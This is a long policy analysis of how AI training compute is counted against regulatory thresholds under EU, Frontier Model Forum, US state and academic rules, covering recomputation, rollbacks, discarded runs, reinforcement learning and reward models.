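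Erben and colleagues also describe the result as a formula for BitNet's inference (the use of a finished model), although the 6 they start from covers a forward and a backward pass in training. And if energy were the measure, an 8-bit operation would have to count for less than a 16-bit one. A discount might be justified if one-bit models turned out to learn much less from each operation, but that would take evidence about capability, which a comparison of energy use doesn't provide.

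The European wording is also unclear about one-bit models. The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, and the Commission's instruction to ignore "floating-point precision" leaves open whether integer additions count. The Frontier Model Forum and the American state laws refer to both integer and floating-point operations.

### Activation recomputation

During a forward pass, every layer produces intermediate values, called activations, which the backward pass uses to work out the adjustments. Storing them takes a lot of memory. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) looked at four models with between 22 billion and a trillion parameters. (This is Jared Casper of Nvidia, not the Stephen Casper of the accounting principles.) Even with each model divided among many chips, the parameters, activations and the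 training program's other data needed more memory per chip than the 80 gigabytes on an A100.

The usual remedy is to throw most of the activations away and calculate them again. In full recomputation, the chips

1. run the forward pass and save only the input to each layer;
2. start the backward pass at the last layer, and run that layer forward again from its saved input to restore its activations;
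3. use the restored activations to work out the adjustments, discard them, and move on to the layer before.

With recomputation, every layer runs forward twice. This adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, so the total rises by a third, from 6PD to 8PD. Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of the model with 22 billion parameters. The forward and backward passes took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with it. The increase was 39% rather than the expected 33% because, with their software, the ordinary backward pass took less than twice as long as the forward pass.

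They also showed that developers can avoid most of this work. Some parts of attention produce large activations that take little arithmetic to recompute. Recomputing only those, which they call selective recomputation, saved 70% of the activation memory for GPT-3 and added 2.7% to the operations. For a model with 530 billion parameters, it saved 65% and added 1.6%. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes full and selective recomputation as the two mainstream techniques, so we can't tell whether recomputation added 2% or 33% without knowing which one a developer used.

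Because of recomputation, utilisation can be measured in two ways. Korthikanti and colleagues take the distinction from the paper on PaLM, a language model that Google described in 2022. Model utilisation covers only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require. Hardware utilisation covers every operation the chips perform, including recomputation. *MLSYSIM* puts PaLM's model utilisation at 46.2% and its hardware utilisation at 57.8%. Using the hardware figure for U in C = N × L × H × U gives a total 25% higher than using the model figure.

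The Commission tells developers to leave out recomputation but asks only for the average "GPU utilisation", without specifying which kind. Developers have to use model utilisation to follow that instruction. Erben and colleagues specify model utilisation, but they also describe the hardware-based method as capturing all computation, even though it leaves out recomputation when used with model utilisation.

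The Frontier Model Forum argues that recomputation should be excluded because it only saves memory and does not make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues list this exclusion among those that let developers hide substantial parts of their work. But their examples involve other activities, such as training a teacher model, and it is hard to construct a good one for recomputation. The second forward pass produces the same numbers as the first, so a developer can't improve a model by moving useful training into it. Recomputation can help indirectly by making room for a larger model or longer texts, but these raise P or the attention term, which are already included in the count.

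A developer could bring its reported total below a regulatory threshold by overstating how much recomputation it did. Suppose its chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and it deducts a quarter for full recomputation. The reported total is 9.75 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. If it actually used selective recomputation, the correct total is about 1.27 × 10^25. Overstating recomputation only lowers the total when the developer counts every operation the chips performed and then subtracts recomputation. The architecture-based formula never includes recomputation, so a regulator who knows P and D can use it to detect the false deduction.

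If recomputation counted, two companies could train identical models on identical data and get totals a third apart because one had chips with more memory. The exclusion is therefore reasonable, provided that the developer also supplies an architecture-based figure. The U.S. state laws have no rule on recomputation, so a model between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 on the 6PD formula would exceed the threshold if its developer used full recomputation and a court decided to count it.

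### How far off an estimate may be

Both methods are approximate, and the guidance allows for error with three percentages that measure different things. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% limits the combined effect of shortcuts, such as leaving out the addition of biases or the routing of tokens between experts. 6PD slightly exceeds this limit for Llama 3.1 405B, because leaving out attention changes the total by more than 6%. The Forum still accepts hardware-based estimates, which can be much further off.

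The Commission's 30% margin applies to the whole estimate. Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24, the true value could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission does not say whether a provider must notify it when the estimate is below the threshold but the margin extends above it.

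The hypothetical model's totals with and without attention are well within 30% of each other, so the annex appears to let the company choose the method that keeps it under the threshold. The requirement to use best judgement offers some protection, since a company that has done the more detailed calculation can hardly claim to believe the rougher one. But that requirement also gives the company a reason to skip the detailed calculation.

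Casper and colleagues allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical to get. They set no percentage for acceptable margins and leave it to regulators to publish them.

To gauge the size of the errors, Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a factor of two is not unusual. The average gap is wider than the Commission's margin, because if a provider reports the lower of two such estimates, the higher one is 40% above it.

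They propose taking the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, which is within about 18% of both when they differ by a factor of 1.4. (An annex to the same study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ, but only by about 1% at a factor of 1.4.) If the invented model's hardware-based estimate were 1.4 times its architecture-based one, or 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.06 × 10^25. This would put the company above the threshold, whereas the Commission's rule would let it report either estimate, provided it honestly considered that estimate accurate.

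Erben and colleagues then round the 18% up to 20% and also use it to decide what developers must track. Under their proposal, developers need not track in detail any activities that together take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. They reason that such amounts fall within the measurement error anyway. But measurement error can raise or lower the total, while leaving work out always lowers it. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 that omitted slightly under 20% of it would report just over 9.6 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues reply, in effect, that thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten, so even a doubling matters little. That is a fair answer for a regulator trying to find the largest models, but the AI Act attaches its duties to a single number, and a company just below it has good reason to care about 20%.

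## Restarts, discarded runs and research experiments

The formula 6PD describes a run that goes from its first step to its last without a hitch. In practice, chips fail, training becomes unstable, and developers give up on whole runs. They also spend months on smaller experiments before the main run begins. All this takes compute but leaves no direct trace in the released model's parameters. It includes

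- steps that the chips repeat after a hardware failure;
- stretches of training that engineers undo because the model stopped learning properly;
- full-scale runs that the developer abandons, or that lose to a better candidate;
- small experiments that settle the design and settings of the main run.

Repeated and undone training steps usually add a few per cent to the compute of the main run. Abandoned runs and experiments can together use more compute than the main run.

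### Steps repeated after a failure

During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. The chips in a large run work through each step together, so one broken chip usually stops them all. Engineers remove the faulty machine, training resumes from the last checkpoint, and the chips redo every step completed since then. If failures happen at random times, the chips redo on average half the steps between two checkpoints after each failure.

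Meta's Llama Team published unusually full records for Llama 3.1 405B. The team recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected and happened about once every three hours. The team attributed about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average, including repeated steps and the wait for a restart.

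The architecture-based formula leaves out repeated steps, as long as D covers only the tokens on the path to the final parameters. Further passes over the same data still count because they shape the parameters. The hardware-based formula includes repeated steps unless the developer subtracts the hours they took. Erben and colleagues want to use the geometric mean of the two estimates, which would in effect count about half of the repeated compute. For example, if repeats add 10% to the hardware-based estimate, the mean rises by about 5%.

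The Frontier Model Forum tells developers to leave out "recomputations", but this refers to activation recomputation, not to steps repeated after a failure. The European Commission has no rule on repeated steps either, and its general principles could support either including or excluding the lost steps. Those steps did not contribute to the model's capabilities, since an uninterrupted run would have produced the same model. But the Commission also wants providers to include any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and the lost steps did update the parameters before the failure erased the result.

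The invented model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and another 1% of that for fine-tuning, so repeated steps would have to add about 10% to pretraining for the total to reach the European threshold. By Meta's figures, repeats could add at most 11%, and only if all the lost time was spent repeating steps rather than waiting.

The problem could grow with the number of chips. Meta used 16,384, but Erben and colleagues report that a cluster at Elon Musk's company xAI reached 100,000 in July 2024. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. With a checkpoint every 20 minutes, the chips would spend roughly 30% of their running time on work that is then lost in a failure. Developers of runs this large have a strong reason to save checkpoints more often, or to let the remaining chips continue when one fails.

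### Stretches that engineers undo

Training can also go wrong when the hardware is working. The model's prediction error normally falls slowly, but sometimes it jumps and does not recover on its own. Engineers then go back to a checkpoint from before the jump, change something, and continue from there, which they call a rollback.

Chowdhery, Narang, Devlin and colleagues (2022) report about 20 such jumps while training PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters. The jumps came at irregular intervals, some of them late in training, and the smaller versions of the model had none. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. When they trained on those batches from a different checkpoint, no jump followed, so the cause was a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model.

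If the engineers discarded about one step for every batch they skipped, they lost between 4,000 and 10,000 steps across the 20 rollbacks, or about 2% to 4% of the run's roughly 255,000 steps.

Meta had a harder time with OPT-175B, which it trained on 992 A100 chips over about two months. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller, Goyal and colleagues (2022) report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and estimate that there were more than 70 automatic restarts as well. When the error jumped, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. At one point during the main run, they switched to a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, partly as a repair and partly as an experiment, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

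Later developers report more stable training. Meta's Llama Team saw few jumps in the error and never had to intervene to correct one. DeepSeek-AI (2024) says in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that it performed no rollbacks.

Whether an undone stretch of training counts depends first on whether it is a "discarded branch", the term that both the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues use for work they exclude. In one sense it clearly is, because the engineers abandoned that path from the checkpoint and the released model came from a different path. The Forum's reason for excluding discarded branches, that "information from such branches is not explicitly included in the final model", also applies.

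Erben and colleagues' test for inputs that depend on the model's current state gives a less clear answer. One of their examples is choosing data according to how the model is performing. Google's engineers did something close to this when they used the training steps they later undid to decide which batches to skip, a choice that made sense only for that model at that moment. On this reading, PaLM's rollbacks count, but a rollback after which engineers only lower the learning rate does not.

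Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether discarded compute counts may depend on whether a person or a program noticed the problem. The exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" covers an engineer who sees the error jump and picks a new learning rate. If a monitoring program detects the jump and automatically goes back and skips the data, no human has learnt anything, so the exclusion doesn't literally apply. The same is true of software that tries hundreds of settings and passes the best ones to the main run. The Commission probably didn't mean to treat automated and manual work differently, but the wording will matter more as developers automate more of their research.

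The American state laws count the computing used for "the original training run", so a model could fall above or below the threshold of 10^26 operations depending on whether its developer went back to a checkpoint or started again. Suppose a developer trains to 6 × 10^25 operations, goes back to the checkpoint at 3 × 10^25, and continues along a new path to 9 × 10^25. Its chips have performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations, apparently all in one run, which puts the model above the threshold. If the developer instead scraps the first attempt and trains a new model from random values to 9 × 10^25, the chips have performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but on a natural reading the released model's original run took only 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

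Restarting training from scratch amounts to rolling back to step zero, so a rule that counts the discarded steps in one case but not the other is hard to defend. Counting only the steps that led to the final model excludes discarded steps in both cases, and anyone can check the count against the step number saved with the final checkpoint.

### Abandoned runs, losing candidates and experiments

The guidance is more explicit about work outside the main run, although gaps remain:

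| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps repeated after a failure | No rule | No rule | No rule; hardware-based estimate includes them | Counted, as work the chips performed |
| Undone stretches | Excluded if they are branches | No rule | Excluded if they are branches | Probably counted |
| Abandoned full-scale runs | Excluded | Excluded if they only taught people something | Excluded | Unclear |
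| Losing candidates | Excluded | Unclear | Excluded | Counted in an earlier version, now unclear |
| Small experiments | Probably excluded | Excluded if they only taught people something | Excluded | Grey area; developer must justify its choice |

Each of the three sets of guidance that favour exclusion has its own reason. The Forum looks at whether information from the discarded work is explicitly in the final model. It refers to branches and versions "of a given model", which may not cover separate small models, but the same reasoning applies to them. Erben and colleagues accept that experiments use significant compute but argue that the experiments contribute to "the general advancement of the field", much as earlier published research does. This argument fits openly published results, but it is less convincing when a company keeps its results secret, because then only its own models benefit.

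The European Commission excludes compute that contributes to a model only through what people learn from it. This covers failed data experiments and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. An abandoned full-scale run also fits this description if the only thing kept from it is what the staff learnt.

In Europe, the regulator may still learn of an abandoned run, because the duty to notify starts with the advance estimate. A company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, gives up halfway, and then trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP will already have told the Commission about the first plan. The Commission won't learn of several runs this way if each is below the threshold on its own.

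Suppose the company behind the invented model trains five candidates, each with 9 × 10^24 FLOP but a different mix of data, and releases the one that does best in tests. The five runs use 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the Forum and Erben et al. would count only the 9 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the released model.

It is unclear whether the Commission would count the four losing runs. They did not contribute to the winner's parameters, which suggests leaving them out. But when a developer generates synthetic samples and trains only on the best, the Commission counts the rejected samples too, because the developer needed them all to make the selection. By the same reasoning, the losing runs would count, since the company had to train all five candidates to pick the best. However, the Commission excludes failed data experiments, and the company could describe each losing run as a failed experiment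 with a data mix. The guidelines don't explain how to distinguish the rejected part of a successful process from a failed experiment.

An earlier version of Casper and colleagues' paper also counted work that the final model did not build on, and gave the example of training several models and selecting the best. The later version counts only compute that the final model built on, and it drops the example. But it still lists excluding discarded branches among the practices that let developers leave out large parts of their work.

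These two positions are hard to reconcile. If "upstream" covers only work that supplies the final model with data or parameters, a discarded branch isn't upstream and can be excluded. If it also covers work that supplies information, every experiment the developer learned from is upstream, including the losing candidates, and the narrower wording makes no difference. Anyone who applies the Casper principles therefore has to state which version they are using and, for the later one, which reading of "upstream."

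### How large this work is

Few developers publish how much compute they use outside the final run. The best public figures come from open research projects, and most of these figures are for emissions or money rather than operations.

The lowest share comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its OLMo models together with the data and code. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) added up the environmental impact of developing a series of models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. Development before the final runs had about half the impact of the final runs, or about a third of the combined total. The figure covers the whole series because the team's experiments served more than one model.

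Zhang and colleagues estimate the emissions from OPT-175B's main run and add that experiments, comparison models and downtime roughly double that figure. BLOOM is a model with 176 billion parameters from the international research project BigScience. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) also counted the project's other computing, including smaller models and evaluations. The final run accounted for a little over a third of the emissions from electricity. Some of the rest would fall outside this section's four kinds of work, since the Commission's guidelines exclude evaluation separately.

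Commercial developers may spend even more on experiments. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2025) cited press reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and most of the rest to running models for users. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5, made up only a minority of the $5 billion.

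OpenAI doesn't publish the compute used for its models, so Epoch AI's estimates for single runs are rough. Epoch AI also had to group all other compute into one category, which includes small experiments, full-scale runs whose models OpenAI never released, and work on models that came out later. Only the unreleased full-scale runs raise much suspicion of a loophole, and nobody outside the company can tell how large they were.

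Scaling experiments alone are unlikely to explain such a large remainder. To choose the size of its largest model, Meta's Llama Team trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP for each. The largest of these runs used less than 0.03% of the final run's compute, so a hundred runs of that size would have used under 3%. A developer that uses more compute for experiments than for final runs must be running a great many experiments, or running some at close to full scale.

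If the invented model's developer worked like the OLMo team, counting experiments would raise the model's pretraining figure from 9 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25 operations. The ratio for OPT gives 1.8 × 10^25, and the one for BLOOM gives about 2.5 × 10^25. These estimates assume that emissions rise in proportion to operations, which is only roughly true because idle chips also use electricity. All three are above the European threshold. A regulator couldn't account for experiments by raising the threshold by a fixed factor, because the ratio varies so much between developers.

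### Whether the exclusion is a loophole

Excluding discarded branches creates a loophole only if the discarded work improves the released model. If the developer merges a branch's parameters into the final model, or trains the final model on its outputs, the branch is no longer simply discarded and other rules apply. Otherwise the branch can contribute only information, such as which design works best or which data to leave out.

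Knowledge gained from experiments can replace a good deal of training. Suppose the developer of the invented model spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and finds a training recipe that makes each operation 20% more effective. Its run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP then produces a model as good as one that would have taken 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP with the old recipe. The experiments have raised the model's capability above the level the threshold was meant to represent without changing its compute count.

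But a competitor that reads about the recipe gets the same improvement without running the experiments. If experiments counted, the company that made the discovery would report 1.2 × 10^25 and the company that copied it would report 9 × 10^24, even though their models were equally capable. Counting experiments therefore suits a law meant to reach developers with large budgets, but not one meant to identify capable models.

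The usual reply to Casper and colleagues is that experiments serve many models, so nobody can say how much of the compute belongs to each. This seems right for small experiments. Their compute is harder to divide than that of a shared dataset, because a dataset has a list of the models that trained on it. Meta's experiments on model size could inform any language model it builds in future, including ones it had not thought of when it released Llama 3.1. If each model carried an equal share, a released model's total would have to fall every time the company used the results again. A rule would also need a cut-off date, because developers still rely on results that are several years old.

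The itemised report that Casper and colleagues want would show a regulator what the developer left out, but it wouldn't produce a number to compare with a threshold.

The reply is much weaker for candidates that a company trains for a single release. All five runs in the earlier example had the same purpose, so their compute belongs to the one model that came out of them. It is harder to tell whether training several candidates benefits a developer enough to be a practical way around a threshold.

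A rough calculation suggests that the benefit of picking the best run depends on how much the candidates differ. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls with about the 0.05th power of compute, so lowering the error by 1% takes about 22% more compute. Suppose the five runs differ only in chance details, such as the order of the data, and their errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.2%. The best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, or 0.23%. The company used five times the compute of a single run to get an improvement that one run with 5% more compute could have given it.

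If the candidates have different designs or data, the best might beat the average by 2%. That is worth about 50% more compute, so the best model would perform like an average one trained with 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. But to keep the extra 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP out of the count, the company has used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on the four models it discarded. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, training those four cost about $25 million. The company could probably have learnt most of what it needed by comparing the same designs at a hundredth of the size.

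Selection takes less compute when the candidates share most of their training. A developer can take a checkpoint near the end of pretraining, finish the run in ten different ways, and release the best result. If each ending takes 2% of the run, the nine discarded endings add 18% to the compute performed, but the Forum's rule excludes them from the count. For the invented model, they amount to 1.6 × 10^24, which would bring the total to 1.07 × 10^25 if a regulator included them.

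There is thus a reasonable case for counting losing candidates and leaving out small experiments, but a company could then call its candidates experiments. A limit based on size would be harder to get round than one based on purpose. A regulator could have developers count every run or branch that started from the same checkpoint as the released model, plus any separate run that used more than a tenth of that model's compute and wasn't for another release. The fraction would be arbitrary, and companies would keep some runs just below it, but those runs would teach them less about how a full-sized model behaves. Google, for example, got no warning from PaLM's smaller versions of the 20 jumps in the large one.

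## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety work

After pretraining, the developer trains the same parameters further. This training shapes the released model directly, so leaving it out is harder to justify than leaving out an abandoned experiment. When Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024 to count only pretraining, later training usually added about 1% more compute. Fine-tuning on chosen examples still takes little compute, but the amount used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Much of that compute goes into producing and scoring the model's own attempts, so a developer who counts only parameter updates would miss it.

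### Fine-tuning on examples

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, takes six operations per parameter for each token, as pretraining does, but uses far fewer tokens. Erben and colleagues estimate the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. They assume 1,000 tokens per example, or 2.43 × 10^15 FLOP per example, and about 9,000 training steps. They guess that each step used 16,000 examples, based on the size of Meta's pretraining batches. Their total is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pretraining compute. Fine-tuning batches are often smaller than pretraining batches, so the true figure may be lower.

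Preference tuning takes even less compute. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to favour the better one in each pair. Erben and colleagues work through the example of Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. A frozen copy of the model first calculates how likely it was to give each answer (two operations per parameter per token). The model then trains on the answers (six operations). With 150 million tokens, this comes to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used for the original model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

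Erben and colleagues would let the developer leave out such a small amount. They add that preference tuning can still strengthen particular capabilities that matter for systemic risk, so they want the regulator to be able to ask for the figure anyway.

Training only a few parameters still takes most of the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. In LoRA, a popular method, the developer freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, often less than 1% of the total. The share of compute is about two thirds by Erben and colleagues' rule of four operations per frozen parameter, while *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes at least 85%. A developer who entered only the added parameters in the formula 6PD would get a total many times too low.

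### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the developer of the invented model, with its 100 billion parameters, trains it to solve mathematical problems. One step might go as follows:

1. The model writes 20 answers to each of 2,000 problems. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that makes 400 million tokens. Writing them takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^19 FLOP.
2. A program or a second model scores the answers.
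3. The training program selects the answers to learn from. Many methods compare answers to the same problem, so they learn nothing from a problem on which all 20 did equally well or badly.
4. The model trains on the selected answers, at six operations per parameter per token. If it uses all of them, this takes 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

Leaving aside the scoring, the compute for the whole stage is

C ≈ 2 × P × G + 6 × P × K

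where G is the number of tokens the model generates and K is the number it trains on. If it trains once on everything it generates, each token takes eight operations per parameter, the figure used in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass by a reference model, usually a frozen copy that keeps the training from changing the model too much. That brings the figure to ten.

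Leaving out generation therefore lowers the count by a quarter if the model trains on every answer, and by much more if it trains on only a few. The table shows the invented model's total after 10,000 such steps, including pretraining and 1% for fine-tuning:

| Share of answers used in training | All generation counted | Rejected answers left out | All generation left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.23 × 10^25 | 1.23 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 |
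| A quarter | 1.05 × 10^25 | 9.89 × 10^24 | 9.69 × 10^24 |
| One in 20 | 1.001 × 10^25 | 9.25 × 10^24 | 9.21 × 10^24 |

In the last two rows, the model is above the European threshold only if the developer counts the answers it threw away.

When problems are hard, generating attempts takes most of the compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts every attempt made before the first correct one. If a model needs 100 attempts of equal length to solve a problem and then trains only on the correct one, generation takes 200 operations per parameter for each token of the solution, and training takes six.

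AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, its search before each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on the result. Since a forward pass takes a third as much compute as a training pass, the search was equivalent to about 1,600 forward passes for every position the program trained on. At the same ratio, a language model developer that used only 10^22 FLOP for updates would use 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP for search, which would bring the invented model's total to about 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP.

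The guidance is fairly clear that compute used to generate answers counts if the answers are used in training, but less clear about rejected answers. The European Commission counts discarded samples when a developer generates synthetic data that it does not publish, and rejected answers fit that description. But the Commission's narrower test for the 10^23 threshold covers only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which may exclude the compute used to generate rejected answers.

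Erben and colleagues count reinforcement learning loops in which the model's outputs determine its later training data. Yet their annex lists "outputs never used as inputs to gradient computations" as a ground for exclusion, which seems to cover rejected answers. For AlphaGo Zero, however, they count the whole search, even though most of the continuations it explored never became training examples. Counting rejected answers is the better rule, because the developer had to generate the bad answers to find the good ones. In methods that score an answer against the average for its problem, the bad answers also affect how much the model learns from the good ones.

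The Frontier Model Forum has no rule on rollouts. Its exclusion of discarded branches concerns versions of a model, so it does not readily apply to individual answers. The US state laws include compute used for "reinforcement learning", which can naturally be read to cover generating answers as well as updating the model.

Developers also need to decide which tokens to count in G. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, while *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* relies on logs of response tokens. The difference is negligible for a short mathematical question. But a coding model might read 80,000 tokens of program files and write 20,000 in reply, so counting only the reply would leave out most of the forward-pass compute.

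### How large this stage has become

DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering, gave outsiders their first good look at large-scale reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that its later training used about 20% of the total compute budget, a share they say they would not have expected a year earlier. Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, puts reinforcement learning for the related R1-Zero at 20% of pretraining compute. The two measures differ slightly, since 20% of the total is 25% of pretraining. Either share would take the hypothetical model past the European threshold, which it reaches once later training adds about 11% to pretraining compute.

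The same article reports that R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would probably have raised the score far less. A total that counts every operation equally therefore understates what reinforcement learning adds, even when the developer includes all the compute used for it.

This helps explain why a newer model can have a lower total than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2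 million on later training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million. If compute fell in proportion to spending, a model that once needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 5.4 × 10^24, just over half the European threshold.

Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate and depends on the test. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is also an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because reinforcement learning on a larger one would have required more experiments, training problems and time than competition allowed. It expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. Pretraining compute had been growing four to five times a year, while compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, and at that rate reasoning training would soon take up the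 whole compute budget.

The highest shares that developers reported in 2026 come from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining itself. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". That would be nearly six times the compute used for the base model, which came from another developer. The 85% may include continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, since Cursor continued the pretraining of an earlier Composer model.

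Cursor's figures are company claims without a published calculation, and they may not be typical of the largest models. Such a share also depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip time. In converting training compute into costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and fine-tuning but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, a stage that takes 30% of the chip time performs only about 18% of the operations. A developer using the hardware-based method should therefore calculate reinforcement learning separately, because applying the pretraining utilisation to it would roughly double the result.

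Toby Ord of the University of Oxford doubts that this growth can continue. Using test results for OpenAI's reasoning models, he finds that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when a model is used typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. He thinks developers could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base. That is a good reason not to extrapolate the growth rate, but reinforcement learning already uses enough compute that counting it can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it.

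In the table's middle row, reinforcement learning makes up 13% of the total. Under Erben and colleagues' 20% rule, unless the regulator asked, the developer could leave it untracked and report 9.09 × 10^24.

### Reward models and verifiers

Something has to score the model's answers. For mathematics and programming, an ordinary program called a verifier can check the result or run tests on the code. Even if the verifier ran for a month on 100,000 processor cores, each performing ten billion operations a second, it would use only about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.03% of the invented model's pretraining compute.

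For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often use a reward model, which learns from examples to predict how good an answer is. It has to read every answer it scores, so *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* adds the reward model's parameters to those of the main model when calculating rollout compute. In the notation used here, this adds 2 × R × G, where R is the number of parameters in the reward model. For the four trillion tokens in the invented model's 10,000 steps, a reward model with 100 billion parameters would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and one with 500 billion would add 4 × 10^24. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score uses even more compute.

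The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models. It also excludes the compute used to train value functions, which predict during reinforcement learning how well an attempt will turn out. It does not say whether running these models counts, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the capabilities of the model being trained. The scores from reward models and value functions clearly contribute, so the safer reading is that the compute used to produce them counts.

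The exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". This probably means that when a model grades its own answers, providers don't have to count its training a second time. Read literally, the wording could exclude the model's entire training, because the model is also its own reward model. The Commission can't have meant this, since it also tells providers to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

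Erben and colleagues look at how closely the two models depend on each other. If a frozen reward model produces signals useful only for the model in training, they count the compute used to run the reward model but not the compute used to train it. If the two models improve each other as they train, they count both. Their example is generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to spot them. By this logic, a developer that keeps retraining its reward model on the main model's latest answers should count that training too.

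However, they exclude the grading in the Tülu example, where GPT-4o scored a fixed collection of answers, because other developers could reuse the graded answers. Part of that collection came from the model in training, so reusable data and model-specific signals are hard to separate. Rollouts from reinforcement learning can be reusable too. *Reuse your FLOPs* describes a method that starts new attempts from the beginnings of earlier solutions, which may come from a very different version of the model.

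An outside grader's compute is also hard to estimate in practice. A developer that pays to use another company's model usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has or what hardware it runs on, so the developer can't confidently apply either of the standard methods.

Under Casper and colleagues' principles, a developer would count both training and running a reward model as upstream work, unless the model was already freely available. Epoch AI criticizes current rules, saying that the compute invested in building reward models "remains entirely unaccounted for". It notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

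Epoch AI is right that reward models matter, but training one may take little compute. Suppose a developer starts from a copy of the invented model, uses it to generate ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and trains the reward model on all of them. At eight operations per parameter per token, generating the answers and training on them takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of pretraining compute. Running the reward model on four trillion tokens takes 100 times as much. The Commission would do more to close the gap by stating that running a reward model counts than by withdrawing its exclusion for training one.

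### Training for safety

Developers also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models refuse dangerous requests or behave more honestly. Casper and colleagues exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society from the count. Without such an exemption, a company just below a threshold might skip safety training to stay under it. They recognise that companies could pass off other work as safety work ("safetywashing"), so they want developers to give a justification that an auditor can check.

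Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training. They argue that safety techniques are often hard to tell apart from techniques that improve capabilities, and that a safety technique can also improve capabilities. For example, training on human preferences can teach a model to refuse a request for help with a weapon, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful for almost any task.

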